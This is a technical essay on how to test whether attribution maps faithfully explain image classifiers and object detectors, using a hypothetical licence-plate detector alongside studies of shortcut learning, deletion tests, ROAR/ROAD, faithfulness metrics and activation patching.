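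The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backward through a model and divides it among the pixels. The deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs in this widely used benchmark had such a tag, which had gone unnoticed.

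The researchers then edited the photographs. When they removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer to "horse". It had also learned to recognize boats by the water around them, and it labeled a shipwreck on land as an airplane.

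High accuracy had hidden the reliance on tags and water because the test photographs contained them too. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that validation and test images often contain the same shortcuts as the training images. This may also be true of the plate detector's images.

The deep network had a shortcut too. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through its maps for all 20 classes without finding it. They then used a program that groups maps with similar patterns, and one group of airplane maps highlighted the edges of the image. The software had padded photographs there to make them square, and for airplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding had a strong effect on the network's output.

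This case counts against the most pessimistic reading of the 2022 study, since the maps revealed a shortcut that nobody was looking for. But finding it required comparing many maps. Laskowski and Sadkowski print maps of only three photographs, and a plate detector could have several strategies that a small selection of maps would not reveal.

In both discoveries, the map suggested where to look, and editing the image provided the causal evidence. The edits would have been just as convincing if the idea of what to edit had come from somewhere else, but a highlighted corner was a very useful clue in a collection of 9,963 photographs.

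### The shortcut or the brightness?

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether a highlighted watermark is evidence that a network learned a shortcut. Their test is one of the few recent ones that have a known answer and include a form of SHAP. They trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs in three settings. In the "confounded" setting, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images had a translucent watermark over part of the picture. In the "balanced" setting, half of the dog images and half of the cat images had it. In the third, none of the training images did.

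The confounded networks did use the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random dog image as more dog-like than a random cat image, was 0.92 on test images similar to their training images but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The balanced networks' AUROC was about 0.89 in every test.

Clark and colleagues then used five methods to map each test image with and without the watermark. One was Gradient SHAP, which estimates SHAP values from gradients instead of masks. In all three settings, every method gave the watermark's area about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent.

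For Gradient SHAP, whether the test image had a watermark explained 63% of the variation in the watermark area's relative importance. Whether the network's training had been confounded or balanced explained only 2%. The area's relative importance was even higher for networks trained without any watermarks than for the others.

When they reversed the color code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, newly trained networks were just as accurate, but Gradient SHAP gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. This may be because Gradient SHAP multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline. If the baseline is zero, a bright watermark is far from it under the usual code but close to it under the reversed one.

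Clark and colleagues argue that the earlier success with the horse tag may be due more to how visually prominent the tag was than to what the classifier had learned. Prominence can't fully explain the success, because Lapuschkin's team confirmed the shortcut by editing the tag, and their deep network's map of the same photograph did not focus on the tag. However, the two classifiers had different designs, and the team used different versions of LRP for them, so the maps might have differed for those reasons.

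The 2% does not prove that the maps ignore the network, partly because Clark and colleagues removed the signs from all the values before comparing them. Two networks might therefore respond to the watermark in opposite directions and still look the same in this analysis. In the 2018 tests, the signs were the part of the Integrated Gradients maps that changed most when the weights became random.

Second, a network can be sensitive to a watermark without having learned a shortcut. The AUROC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on the confounded ones, so the watermark did affect their outputs. A map that highlights the watermark could therefore be correct about causal use. The experiment shows that these maps are poor evidence of what was *informative in training*. To test whether they track causal use, the researchers would need to compare the importance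 a map gives each watermark with the change in the output when they remove that watermark.

The result may also not apply to SHAP maps made by masking. With masking, a sticker that the detector ignores gets a value of zero, however bright it is. Visual prominence can still affect these maps through the fill color, as it may have in the Warsaw maps.

Another way to get a known answer is to write the model by hand. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides small models with explicit formulas, from which it derives the correct attribution for each input relative to a chosen baseline. Such tests can catch an error in SHAP software, but they can't show what a detector with millions of learned weights does with a photograph of a car.

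### What the plate map would have to pass

A useful test of the plate map would compare detectors that all find the plate, but for different, known reasons. If they all draw nearly the same box, differences between their maps can't come from one detector failing to find the plate. One detector could be trained on photographs with a planted shortcut, and a control on the same photographs without it. To pass the test, the map would have to highlight the shortcut for the first detector but not for the control when both are given the same photograph.

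The experiments with blue dots for D-RISE and square markers for VX-CODE come close to testing this, because both methods highlighted the planted cue. Checking for false alarms would mean mapping an ordinary detector on photographs with the same dots and markers. This check matters because, in the 2022 study, the maps of normal networks highlighted a tag that the networks ignored.

A map that passes with one kind of cue could still fail with another. The methods that found a hospital tag on a hand X-ray did badly with a blurred background, and a plate detector's shortcut might be more like the blur. Passing with a planted sticker would therefore support using the map to check whether the detector relies on small, visible objects near the plate, but not whether it relies on sharpness, lighting or the plate's usual position in the frame.

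## What do deletion and insertion tests measure?

An engineer can run deletion and insertion tests on a finished plate detector with only a photograph and its attribution map. The tests don't require a second detector with a known shortcut for comparison, which the engineer usually doesn't have. *RISE* (2018), which introduced the forerunner of D-RISE, proposed both tests as an alternative to comparing maps with hand-drawn boxes.

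A deletion test covers the regions of the photograph one at a time, starting with the one the map ranks highest, and reruns the model after each step. If the map ranks the regions correctly, the model's score should drop sharply early on. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and uncovers the regions in the same order, so with a good map the score should rise early.

The test result is the area under the curve of the score plotted against the share of the image changed. A small area is good for deletion, and a large one for insertion. Petsiuk and colleagues adapted both tests to object detectors by tracking the similarity between the target detection and the detector's output for the altered image.

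### A worked example

Detector D is another invented example. Its photograph has four segments: the plate, the bumper, the lights and the road. We treat them as equal in size. The road never changes the score, which is 0 when nothing is visible.

| Visible segments | Score |
|---|---|
| Plate | 0.6 |
| Bumper | 0.3 |
| Lights | 0 |
| Plate and bumper | 0.8 |
| Plate and lights | 0.6 |
| Bumper and lights | 0.7 |
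| Plate, bumper and lights | 0.9 |

The exact Shapley values are 0.45 for the plate, 0.35 for the bumper, 0.1 for the lights and 0 for the road. A simpler method covers one segment at a time in the intact photograph and records the drop in score. This gives 0.2 for the plate, 0.3 for the bumper, 0.1 for the lights and 0 for the road. The SHAP map therefore ranks the plate first, while the one-at-a-time map ranks the bumper first.

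| Segments covered or uncovered | Deletion, SHAP | Deletion, one at a time | Insertion, SHAP | Insertion, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Area under the curve | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The area under the curve is the mean of the four steps' values, where each step's value is the average of the scores at its start and end. For the first deletion curve, this is (0.8 + 0.35 + 0 + 0) / 4, or about 0.29.

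The one-at-a-time map scores better on the deletion test and the SHAP map scores better on the insertion test, although both maps describe the same detector without error. The results differ because covering the bumper in the intact photograph lowers the detector's score more than covering the plate does, but showing the plate alone raises the score more than showing the bumper alone.

Both tests use only the order in which a map ranks the segments. A map that gave the plate 0.89 and the other segments almost nothing would get the same areas as the SHAP map if it ranked all the segments in the same order.

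*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real photograph, while insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from it. The paper also notes that sharper maps tend to do better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion. The same mapping method can therefore look best or mediocre depending on which result a paper emphasizes.

### Images unlike the training data

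A deletion curve may fall because the covered region contained something the detector used, or because the detector performs poorly on images full of flat patches, which were not in its training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant color. The accuracy of a classifier trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new classifier trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the useful information, so the first classifier had failed mainly because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

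Their test, ROAR (Remove and Retrain), adds this retraining to the deletion test. For each mapping method, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trained networks from scratch on the altered images and measured their accuracy. If a method works well, replacing the pixels it ranks highest should lower accuracy more than replacing randomly chosen pixels. Most of the basic methods they tested did no better than random choice.

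They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as features were removed, so this ranking looked good. When the model was retrained, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

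But retraining changes the model. Suppose a plate detector relies only on plates and its map correctly marks them. If an analyst grayed out every plate and retrained, the new detector could learn to rely on bumpers instead, and its accuracy might hardly fall. ROAR would then give the correct map a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the original one, and that accuracy may stay high when other features contain the same information.

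The new detector could also learn to look for gray rectangles. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a classifier must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so the test removes pixels on that side. A retrained classifier can then get the right answer from where the pixels are missing.

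They separate this leak from the information in the surviving pixels with an identity from information theory:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

Here C is the correct class, M is the shape of the removed region, and x′ is the image after filling. I measures how much information one quantity gives about another. The left side determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the surviving pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the class information in the shape of the removed region. The last term can cancel the second, but it is zero if the fill makes that shape obvious.

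Their remedy, ROAD (Remove and Debias), fills the gap with a noisy blend of neighboring pixels, which makes the gap's outline hard to recover. It also skips the retraining, reducing computation by up to 99%. With this fill, the ranking of methods depended much less on whether the test removed the most or least important pixels first. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) includes ROAD to guard against the same leak in ordinary deletion and insertion tests.

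Blurring an attribution map can improve its ROAR and ROAD results, even though blurring uses no information about the model and so can't make the map more informative about how the model works. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred existing maps and ran both tests again. The ROAR result improved in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

The likely reason is that deleting pixels according to a blurred map removes solid patches instead of scattered pixels. Song and colleagues measured the effect of this difference using random masks on photographs of birds. After they removed half of each image and retrained the model, accuracy was 71% when the removed half was scattered pixels and 28% when it was one random rectangle.

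Testing a SHAP map made from superpixels also removes solid patches, so the map could beat a pixel-by-pixel map because of its shape alone. Smoothness may also partly explain why human gaze maps beat gradient-based maps of object detectors in the study by Liu and colleagues.

### Four ways to remove part of a scan

The choice of fill can determine whether a deletion test detects any difference between maps. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) used 116 test scans to study seven mapping methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. For the five methods that explain a particular class, they compared four ways of removing regions.

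The "black" and "white" fills were values far outside the range in any test scan. The third fill was the darkest value in the scan. The fourth method, attention masking, needs no fill because the network is a transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and can leave patches out of the calculation.

| Removal method | Deletion area, best map | Deletion area, random order | Difference |
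|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.346 | 0.355 | 0.009 |
| White | 0.332 | 0.409 | 0.077 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.323 | 0.476 | 0.153 |
| Attention masking | 0.336 | 0.512 | 0.176 |

With the black fill, the best map was barely distinguishable from a random order. Confidence apparently collapsed as soon as any black patches appeared, wherever they were. Attention masking separated the methods best. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied for first at 0.336, while the others scored between 0.41 and 0.45.

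Poolpol and colleagues conclude that attribution methods perform about as well as random masking when masked areas are filled with a fixed intensity. Their figures clearly support this only for black fills. Filling with the darkest value in the scan worked nearly as well as attention masking, perhaps because that value appeared in the network's training data.

This helps somewhat with plate detectors. YOLOv5 is a convolutional network and can't leave out a patch, but an analyst can choose a fill within the normal range of brightness, such as the mean color. The resulting image may still be unusual, because a large flat patch can be strange even when its color is ordinary.

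The study also compared the maps' appearance with their scores. On a malignant scan, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, so a doctor might have accepted any of their maps, yet the methods' deletion areas differed widely. The comparison is loose because the areas are averages over all three groups of scans, while the maps come from single examples. Still, it suggests that a highlighted plate is not a reliable sign that a map would do well on a deletion test.

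### Regenerating the input

Another response to strange images is to fine-tune the model so that masked inputs are less unfamiliar to it, as *F-Fidelity* (2024) does. This takes less compute than training from scratch, but the test still uses a different model from the one the map explains.

An analyst can avoid this by leaving the model unchanged and replacing the removed content with something realistic. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) does this for detectors of crimes and accidents in surveillance video. These detectors work on numerical features that another network extracts from the video, so the researchers regenerated the features instead of the pixels.

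They first trained a network to describe each video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, such as a police officer, an arrest and a restrained suspect. They then removed the chains that led to an outcome and used a diffusion model, a type of generator, to produce new features from the reduced graph. They measured the loss in the detector's accuracy in points of AUC, which describes how well the detector ranks anomalous frames above normal ones.

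A realistic fill can still mislead, so they ran three checks on six detectors:

- Regenerating the features from the complete graph changed accuracy by 0.3 points at most, so the regeneration itself did little harm.
- Removing the outcome chains cost between 4.23 and 6.78 points. Removing the same number of random parts of the graph changed accuracy by between −1.13 and +1.45 points.
- The random removals altered the features about as much as the targeted ones did, so the size of the change doesn't explain the difference.

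They also built a generator that was bound to mislead, because they trained it to make the features with the outcome chains removed differ from the originals. With this generator, removing the chains did clearly more damage than a random removal for only one of the six detectors. The detectors were reacting to how unusual the new features were. Similarly, a generator trained to make cars without plates look very different from cars with plates could lower a plate detector's score regardless of what the detector relied on.

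This influence also affects D'Amicantonio and Bondarev's preferred version. The network that encodes the graph was trained to make removed outcome chains stand out, and without that training, targeted and random removals had the same small effect. They therefore describe their result as dependence on the content the graph encodes, and don't claim to have cleanly removed a concept from the video.

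### Testing SHAP with its own fill

A SHAP map has an advantage if the deletion test fills hidden segments the same way the SHAP calculation did. Every score on detector D's deletion and insertion curves was also used to calculate its Shapley values. The test therefore measures how well the map summarizes those scores, but it can't check whether the scores describe the detector's behavior on ordinary photographs.

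Shanklin and colleagues prove that this advantage can guarantee SHAP the best result. They examined a method that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for telling rejected loan applicants the main reasons for the decision. The method calculates Shapley values by replacing the applicant's details with those of an approved applicant, then names the factors with the highest values. Shanklin and colleagues built a faithfulness measure from the same replacements and the KernelSHAP weights. This measure is the correlation between the fall in the model's score and the share of the named factors that were replaced. No other list of the same length can do better on it than the SHAP list.

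They used the proof to show what the bank's method assumes. The proof also means that a top score on such a measure would not be independent evidence for SHAP, because SHAP gets one by construction.

The same weakness would affect a deletion test of the detector that switches from the bumper to the plate whenever a gray patch appears. Covering the plate with gray first drops the detector's score from 0.9 to 0 in one step, so its misleading SHAP map gets the best possible result.

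Running the test with a different fill removes the built-in advantage, but a poor result would then be hard to interpret because a new baseline can also change the correct Shapley values.

### Confident and doubtful detections

An engineer might want to know whether maps are less trustworthy for plates that the detector finds with low confidence. Deletion areas give a misleading answer, as Florez-Zela (2026) found for pedestrians in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*.

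The detector was YOLOv8s, a later model in the same family as the Warsaw model. Florez-Zela chose 300 detected pedestrians from each of two datasets of photographs recorded from moving vehicles, PIE and JAAD, with 100 in each third of the confidence range, and made attribution maps of them with D-RISE and EigenCAM. EigenCAM displays the strongest pattern of activity in one layer of the network, regardless of which detection the analyst wants to explain.

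The deletion test used a crop around each pedestrian, about three times the width and height of the box, and replaced removed pixels with zeros. As in the Warsaw study, the score was confidence times IoU. These are the average areas for D-RISE:

| Confidence group | PIE | JAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Middle | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| High | 0.200 | 0.161 |

The area under the deletion curve tended to be larger when the detection scored higher on the intact crop, with a rank correlation of 0.70 for PIE and 0.82 for JAAD. EigenCAM showed a similar correlation of 0.74 over both datasets. Because a smaller area counts as more faithful, the maps of the least confident detections look best.

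The area under a deletion curve depends partly on the detector's initial score. Suppose detector D also finds a distant plate, and every score for that photograph is one-third of the corresponding score for the earlier one. The curve has the same shape but starts at 0.3 instead of 0.9, so the area for the SHAP map falls from 0.29 to 0.10. Because a smaller area counts as better, the map appears three times as good, although it ranks the same segments in the same order.

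Dividing each area by its starting score would give 0.32 for both photographs. Florez-Zela tried this correction but found it unstable when the starting score was very low, and relied mainly on comparing pedestrians with similar starting scores. A gap between the datasets remained in the three middle ranges, from 0.2 to 0.8, where the D-RISE areas were larger for PIE by 0.034, 0.043 and 0.048. The difference was not statistically significant in the lowest and highest ranges, or in any range for EigenCAM.

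Both datasets were tested with the same detector and mapping method, so something about the images must have affected the results. Florez-Zela suggests that the pedestrians' size, objects blocking the view and lighting may have played a role, but the samples were too small to confirm this.

An analyst would therefore learn little about the quality of plate maps by comparing the average deletion areas of high- and low-confidence detections, and should compare plates with similar starting scores instead. If the test uses the whole photograph and the Warsaw score, the starting score is the confidence, because the target box has an IoU of 1 with itself. If the test uses a crop, the analyst has to measure the score again on the crop. Among Florez-Zela's low-confidence pedestrians, the deletion area correlated strongly with the score on the crop but hardly at all with confidence in the full image.

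Even with matched scores, a result for sharp daytime photographs from one car park may not hold for a road camera at night.

D-RISE also beat EigenCAM, with an average deletion area of 0.112 against 0.350. Part of the difference may arise because D-RISE's masks set hidden pixels to zero, as the deletion test does. EigenCAM was also at a disadvantage because its maps aren't specific to the target. In the MRI study, making Grad-CAM's maps less specific by averaging them over the three classes raised its deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order.

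Very confident detections cause a different problem. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) applied Grad-CAM to deepfake detectors. When a detector was good at recognizing a type of fake, its scores were nearly always close to 1, which compressed the deletion curves. An initial analysis based on those curves ranked the cases in the opposite order to every other measure.

Biswas then divided each image into 64 squares, covered one at a time, and calculated the rank correlation between each square's importance on the map and how much covering it changed the score. By this measure, the maps were *more* faithful where the detector was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.94 across 20 types of fake. This doesn't contradict Florez-Zela's result, which concerns the score for one detection rather than accuracy on a whole group of images. But together the two results show that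 the choice of measure could easily reverse the answer to the engineer's question.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), a study of models that make decisions from text, offers another way to deal with scores near 1. Suppose two phrases in a medical note each point to an emergency. Removing one might greatly reduce the model's internal evidence, from 4.5 to 2.8 on a logarithmic scale, while the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. Delaunay therefore also measures changes on the logarithmic scale. This could work for a plate detector's confidence, but confidence times IoU isn't a probability, so its logarithmic version wouldn't have as clear a meaning.

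### Measures that rank maps in opposite order

Detector D's two maps each did better than the other on one test. Shanklin and colleagues argue that we should expect such disagreements because different measures of faithfulness test different claims about the model. They use three measures to show this.

*Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the detector's score when the analyst covers the regions that a map ranks highest. A large drop supports the claim that the detector depends on those regions. *Sufficiency* is the drop when only those regions stay visible. A small drop supports the claim that they are enough for the detection.

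*Infidelity* treats the map's numbers as predictions. The analyst covers a set of segments S, adds up their values on the map and compares the total with the actual drop in score. For segments, infidelity is the average over the chosen sets of

$$\Big(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i - \big[v(N) - v(N \setminus S)\big]\Big)^2$$

where φᵢ is the map's value for segment i, v(N) is the score of the intact photograph, and v(N \ S) is the score with the segments in S covered. A small value is good. Unlike the other two measures, infidelity depends on the size of the map's numbers as well as their order.

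For detector D, comprehensiveness and sufficiency test each map's top segment, which is the plate for SHAP and the bumper for the one-at-a-time map.

| Measure | SHAP map | One-at-a-time map | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.2 | 0.3 | One at a time |
| Sufficiency | 0.3 | 0.6 | SHAP |
| Infidelity, covering each segment separately | 0.016 | 0 | One at a time |
| Infidelity, covering everything at once | 0 | 0.09 | SHAP |

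The two infidelity results use the same formula and differ only in which segments the analyst covers. The one-at-a-time map exactly predicts the effect of covering a single segment, but its values add up to 0.6, so it underestimates the effect of covering the whole photograph, which is 0.9. The SHAP values add up to 0.9 but overstate the effect of covering just the plate.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that these metrics can conflict, using a model with four features and three explanations of it. One explanation is best on infidelity, another on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the conflict doesn't depend on strange behavior.

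They attribute these conflicts to the word "faithful", which leaves open what an explanation is meant to show. They think whoever chooses a measure must therefore justify that choice by the explanation's intended use. They don't regard the conflicts as measurement errors, because each measure can be calculated exactly and still disagree with the others. They also don't blame rival ideas of what faithfulness is, because all three measures compare an explanation with the model's behavior.

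A road authority that wants to know whether mud on plates will cause missed detections needs something like comprehensiveness, ideally measured with mud-colored patches. A company that wants to save storage by keeping only a small crop of each photo needs sufficiency. An engineer who reads "0.45" on a map as the score that would be lost without the plate is assuming that the map has low infidelity when single segments are covered, but detector D loses only 0.2.

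The intended use doesn't always settle the choice. In the loan example, Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history and high use of existing credit. These two factors raise the model's risk score by 4 together, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 each, so a letter with room for two reasons would name the late payments and the recent applications. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the letter.

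That seems to favor ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone. But if either half of the pair alone were enough to raise the score by 4, correcting only one would leave the score unchanged, and this ranking would give neither any credit. The same problem would arise with a plate detector that can work from either the plate or the bumper.

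## What do interventions inside the network add?

Deletion and insertion tests can at best confirm that a map marks the regions the detector relies on. They don't show which of many possible things the detector computes from those pixels. When a map highlights the plate, for example, the detector might be relying on the characters, the border or the contrast with the bumper.

An analyst can tell these cases apart without looking inside the network, by painting over the characters, erasing the border or repainting the bumper in the plate's color. Other differences are harder to detect this way. Suppose two detectors both need the characters and the border. One, the "assembler", has a separate internal signal for each feature and reports a plate when both signals are strong. The other, the "matcher", compares the region with a template of a whole plate. Both fail when either feature is missing,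 so they could give the same score on every edited photograph. Claim 4, that the map describes the internal computation, is about this kind of difference, and testing it requires changing something inside the network.

### Tracing one channel at a time

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) observe in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* that attribution maps for detectors tend to resemble the predicted box. Such a map adds little to what the user already knows, especially when the detector uses no context. They therefore make a separate map for each channel. A channel is one of the many grids of numbers in a convolutional layer, and it shows where the network responded to one learned pattern.

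Their method, L-CRP, extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used to find the horse tag. It starts with the class score of one predicted box and works backward. If unit j has relevance R_j, then unit i in the layer before it receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

where z_ij is the amount that unit i contributed to unit j, and z_j is the total of all such contributions. If a unit with a relevance of 0.6 has two inputs that contributed 2 and 1, they receive 0.4 and 0.2.

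L-CRP ranks the channels in a chosen layer by their total relevance. To map one channel, it discards the relevance of the layer's other channels and traces the rest back to the pixels. The researchers then infer what the channel responds to from the images in which it was most relevant. L-CRP starts from the class score alone, so unlike the Warsaw score, it doesn't mix confidence with box position.

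Dreyer and colleagues applied L-CRP to YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 detectors trained on COCO, and to two networks that label every pixel. To test whether the channel ranking was faithful, they set channels to zero, starting with the most relevant, and measured the fall in the class score. Their summary score for YOLOv5 was 2.43 with the best version of relevance propagation, 1.81 with Grad-CAM and 1.49 when they ranked channels by activity. A channel can be very active because of something in the photograph unrelated to the detection being explained.

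The *context score* measures how much of a channel's evidence lies outside the object:

$$C_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\text{positive relevance outside the box in image } j}{\text{total positive relevance in image } j}$$

Both amounts come from the map for channel i, and n is the number of images. If a channel always had 0.1 of its positive relevance on the plate and 0.3 on the bumper, its context score would be 0.75. The score depends on the class as well as the channel. For example, one YOLOv6 channel responded to a wavy texture that appears in blankets, birds' feathers and the water around boats.

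A channel with a high context score should react strongly when the background changes. Dreyer and colleagues tested this by covering the backgrounds of 60 detections with noise, gray or a random color, at full and half strength. They measured each channel's sensitivity as the relative change in its relevance, so a fall from 0.4 to 0.1 counts as 0.75. They then compared the sensitivities with context scores from several methods.

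| Source of the context score | Correlation with sensitivity | Typical gap, YOLOv5 | Typical gap, YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-CRP | 69.4% | 15.7 points | 16.7 points |
| Channel activity | 65.1% | 37.7 points | 41.4 points |
| Grad-CAM | 24.7% | 25.9 points | 23.1 points |

L-CRP clearly beat Grad-CAM on both measures. Its correlation was only slightly higher than that of plain channel activity, but activity greatly overestimated the use of context, as the large gaps show. The test measures sensitivity as the change in a channel's *relevance*, which itself comes from a backward pass through the network, so it doesn't show how much the detector's output changed.

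### The dog and the frisbee

Dreyer and colleagues found that some of the channels that mattered for frisbee detections in YOLOv6 responded to dogs. To test this, they removed the dog from a photograph and filled the gap with realistic background, and the detector missed the frisbee. They also set the dog channels to zero without altering the photographs, which reduced the frisbee's output by about 6%. Zeroing those channels had no significant effect on photographs without a dog.

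As with the horse tag, editing the photograph confirmed what the maps had suggested, but the two effects differ greatly in size. The 6% fall is in the logit, the class score before the network converts it to a value between 0 and 1. If the logit were 2, a 6% fall would lower the confidence only from 0.88 to 0.87, which would rarely cause a missed detection.

Other channels may also have carried information about the dog, or the frisbee's score may already have been close to the detection cutoff. The fill could have disturbed the area around the frisbee. Filling in a region of the same size elsewhere near the frisbee would have helped test this last explanation.

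They found a similar dependence between surfboards and people. Switching off the "person" channels hurt surfboard detections more than switching off the "surfboard" channels hurt person detections, and in some photographs zeroing three background channels was enough to make the detector miss the board. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appeared with a person, but only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard. License plates are like surfboards in this respect, since nearly every plate in a street photograph is on a vehicle. A plate detector could therefore also learn from context, though this doesn't show that the Warsaw detector did.

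### Copying activity between photographs

Setting a channel to zero shows that the detector needs it, but not what information it carries. Activation patching gets closer to this by copying activity from one run of the network into another. *Activation* is the general term for the numbers that a network's units produce. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes the procedure, which for a plate would work as follows:

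1. Run the detector on a "clean" photograph of a car with a normal plate and save the activations.
2. Run it on a "corrupted" copy in which the plate has no characters.
3. Run it on the corrupted copy again, but replace the activations at one chosen place with those saved from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the detection score recovers.

Suppose the clean score is 0.9, the corrupted score is 0.3 and the patched score is 0.75. The patch restores (0.75 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or 75%, of the difference. The chosen place therefore carries information about the characters, and later layers use that information. If blanking the plate hadn't lowered the score, there would be nothing to restore, and the detector probably wouldn't need the characters.

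Each patch requires another run of the network, so a thorough search is slow. At D-RISE's speed, patching 512 whole channels one at a time would take about seven seconds. Patching each channel separately at every cell of a 20-by-20 grid would take about 48 minutes for one layer and one pair of photographs.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used patching on a vision transformer that counts black shapes on a blank background. The network keeps a set of numbers, called a token, for each section of the image, and computes its answer from an additional summary token. Their clean image had two shapes, A and B, and the corrupted one had only A.

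In the early layers, copying B's token from the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the middle layers, copying A's token also changed the answer to 2, even though A was in both images. A's token had apparently picked up information about the whole image. In the final layers, only copying the summary token changed the answer. The general pattern held in 20 pairs of images, but with three or four objects, copying tokens often failed to restore the full count.

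This result is a reason to be cautious about maps computed at an intermediate layer, such as those from Grad-CAM. Activity at the plate's position in a late layer may include information from the bumper, because each cell in that layer draws on a wide area of the photograph. A highlight over the plate could therefore partly reflect evidence from outside it.

Huang and Chang also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the count from individual tokens. In the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the summary token with over 90% accuracy, but patching that token had no effect on the answer. So finding information about plate characters inside a detector wouldn't prove that the detector uses it.

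Most of this research is recent, and *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes such work on vision transformers as still emerging. YOLOv5 has channels and grid cells instead of tokens, so an analyst can apply the method to it but can't assume that the findings will hold.

### Testing a proposed algorithm

A successful patch shows where useful information is, but not the whole calculation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes how to test a proposed calculation. The researcher writes it down as a simple algorithm, matches the algorithm's variables to places in the network, and checks whether swapping values has the same effect in both.

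Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it first adds x and y, stores the result at a place called L₁, and then adds z. If the hypothesis is right, the network stores 4 + 5 = 9 at L₁ when given 4, 5 and 6. Copying that activity into the run on 1, 2 and 3 should then change the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. The hypothesized algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if every such swap, for each of the algorithm's variables, gives the predicted output.

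The same test could distinguish the assembler from the matcher. Under the assembler hypothesis, one set of channels signals characters, another signals a border, and the detector reports a plate only if both signals are present.

| Run | Character signal | Border signal | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank plate with a border | Absent | Present | No plate |
| Characters painted directly on the bumper | Present | Absent | No plate |
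| Blank plate, with the character signal copied from the painted bumper | Present | Present | Plate |

Neither photograph alone should produce a detection, but the combination should. This prediction is demanding, and the matcher has no separate character signal to copy. The copying would have to come after the early layers, because copying early activity is nearly the same as pasting the characters' pixels onto the blank plate.

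Real networks rarely match a simple algorithm perfectly. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes "interchange intervention accuracy", the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. This number can be misleadingly high if most swaps should change nothing. Two yes-or-no signals give 16 combinations of starting and source photographs, and swapping the character signal should change the output in only four, so a set of channels with no effect would score 75%. The 2021 study avoided this problem by reporting success rates for swaps that changed the output.

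That study tested language models on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It compared a BERT model, which was 88% accurate, with an older type of network that was 46% accurate. For each place in the network, the researchers tried a million ordered pairs of examples. For almost every step tested, the proposed algorithm matched BERT on a substantial subset of the examples. The subsets for the older network were much smaller. Even for BERT, the algorithm was only a partial description.

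To support claim 4, an analyst would have to name an algorithm, say where the detector carries out each step, and show that swaps have the predicted effects. An attribution map supplies none of this. The 2021 paper gives the example of a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2. One internal unit holds 3 + 4 and another holds 5 + 2. Integrated Gradients correctly gives each unit a value of 7, but these values don't show that the units add different numbers.

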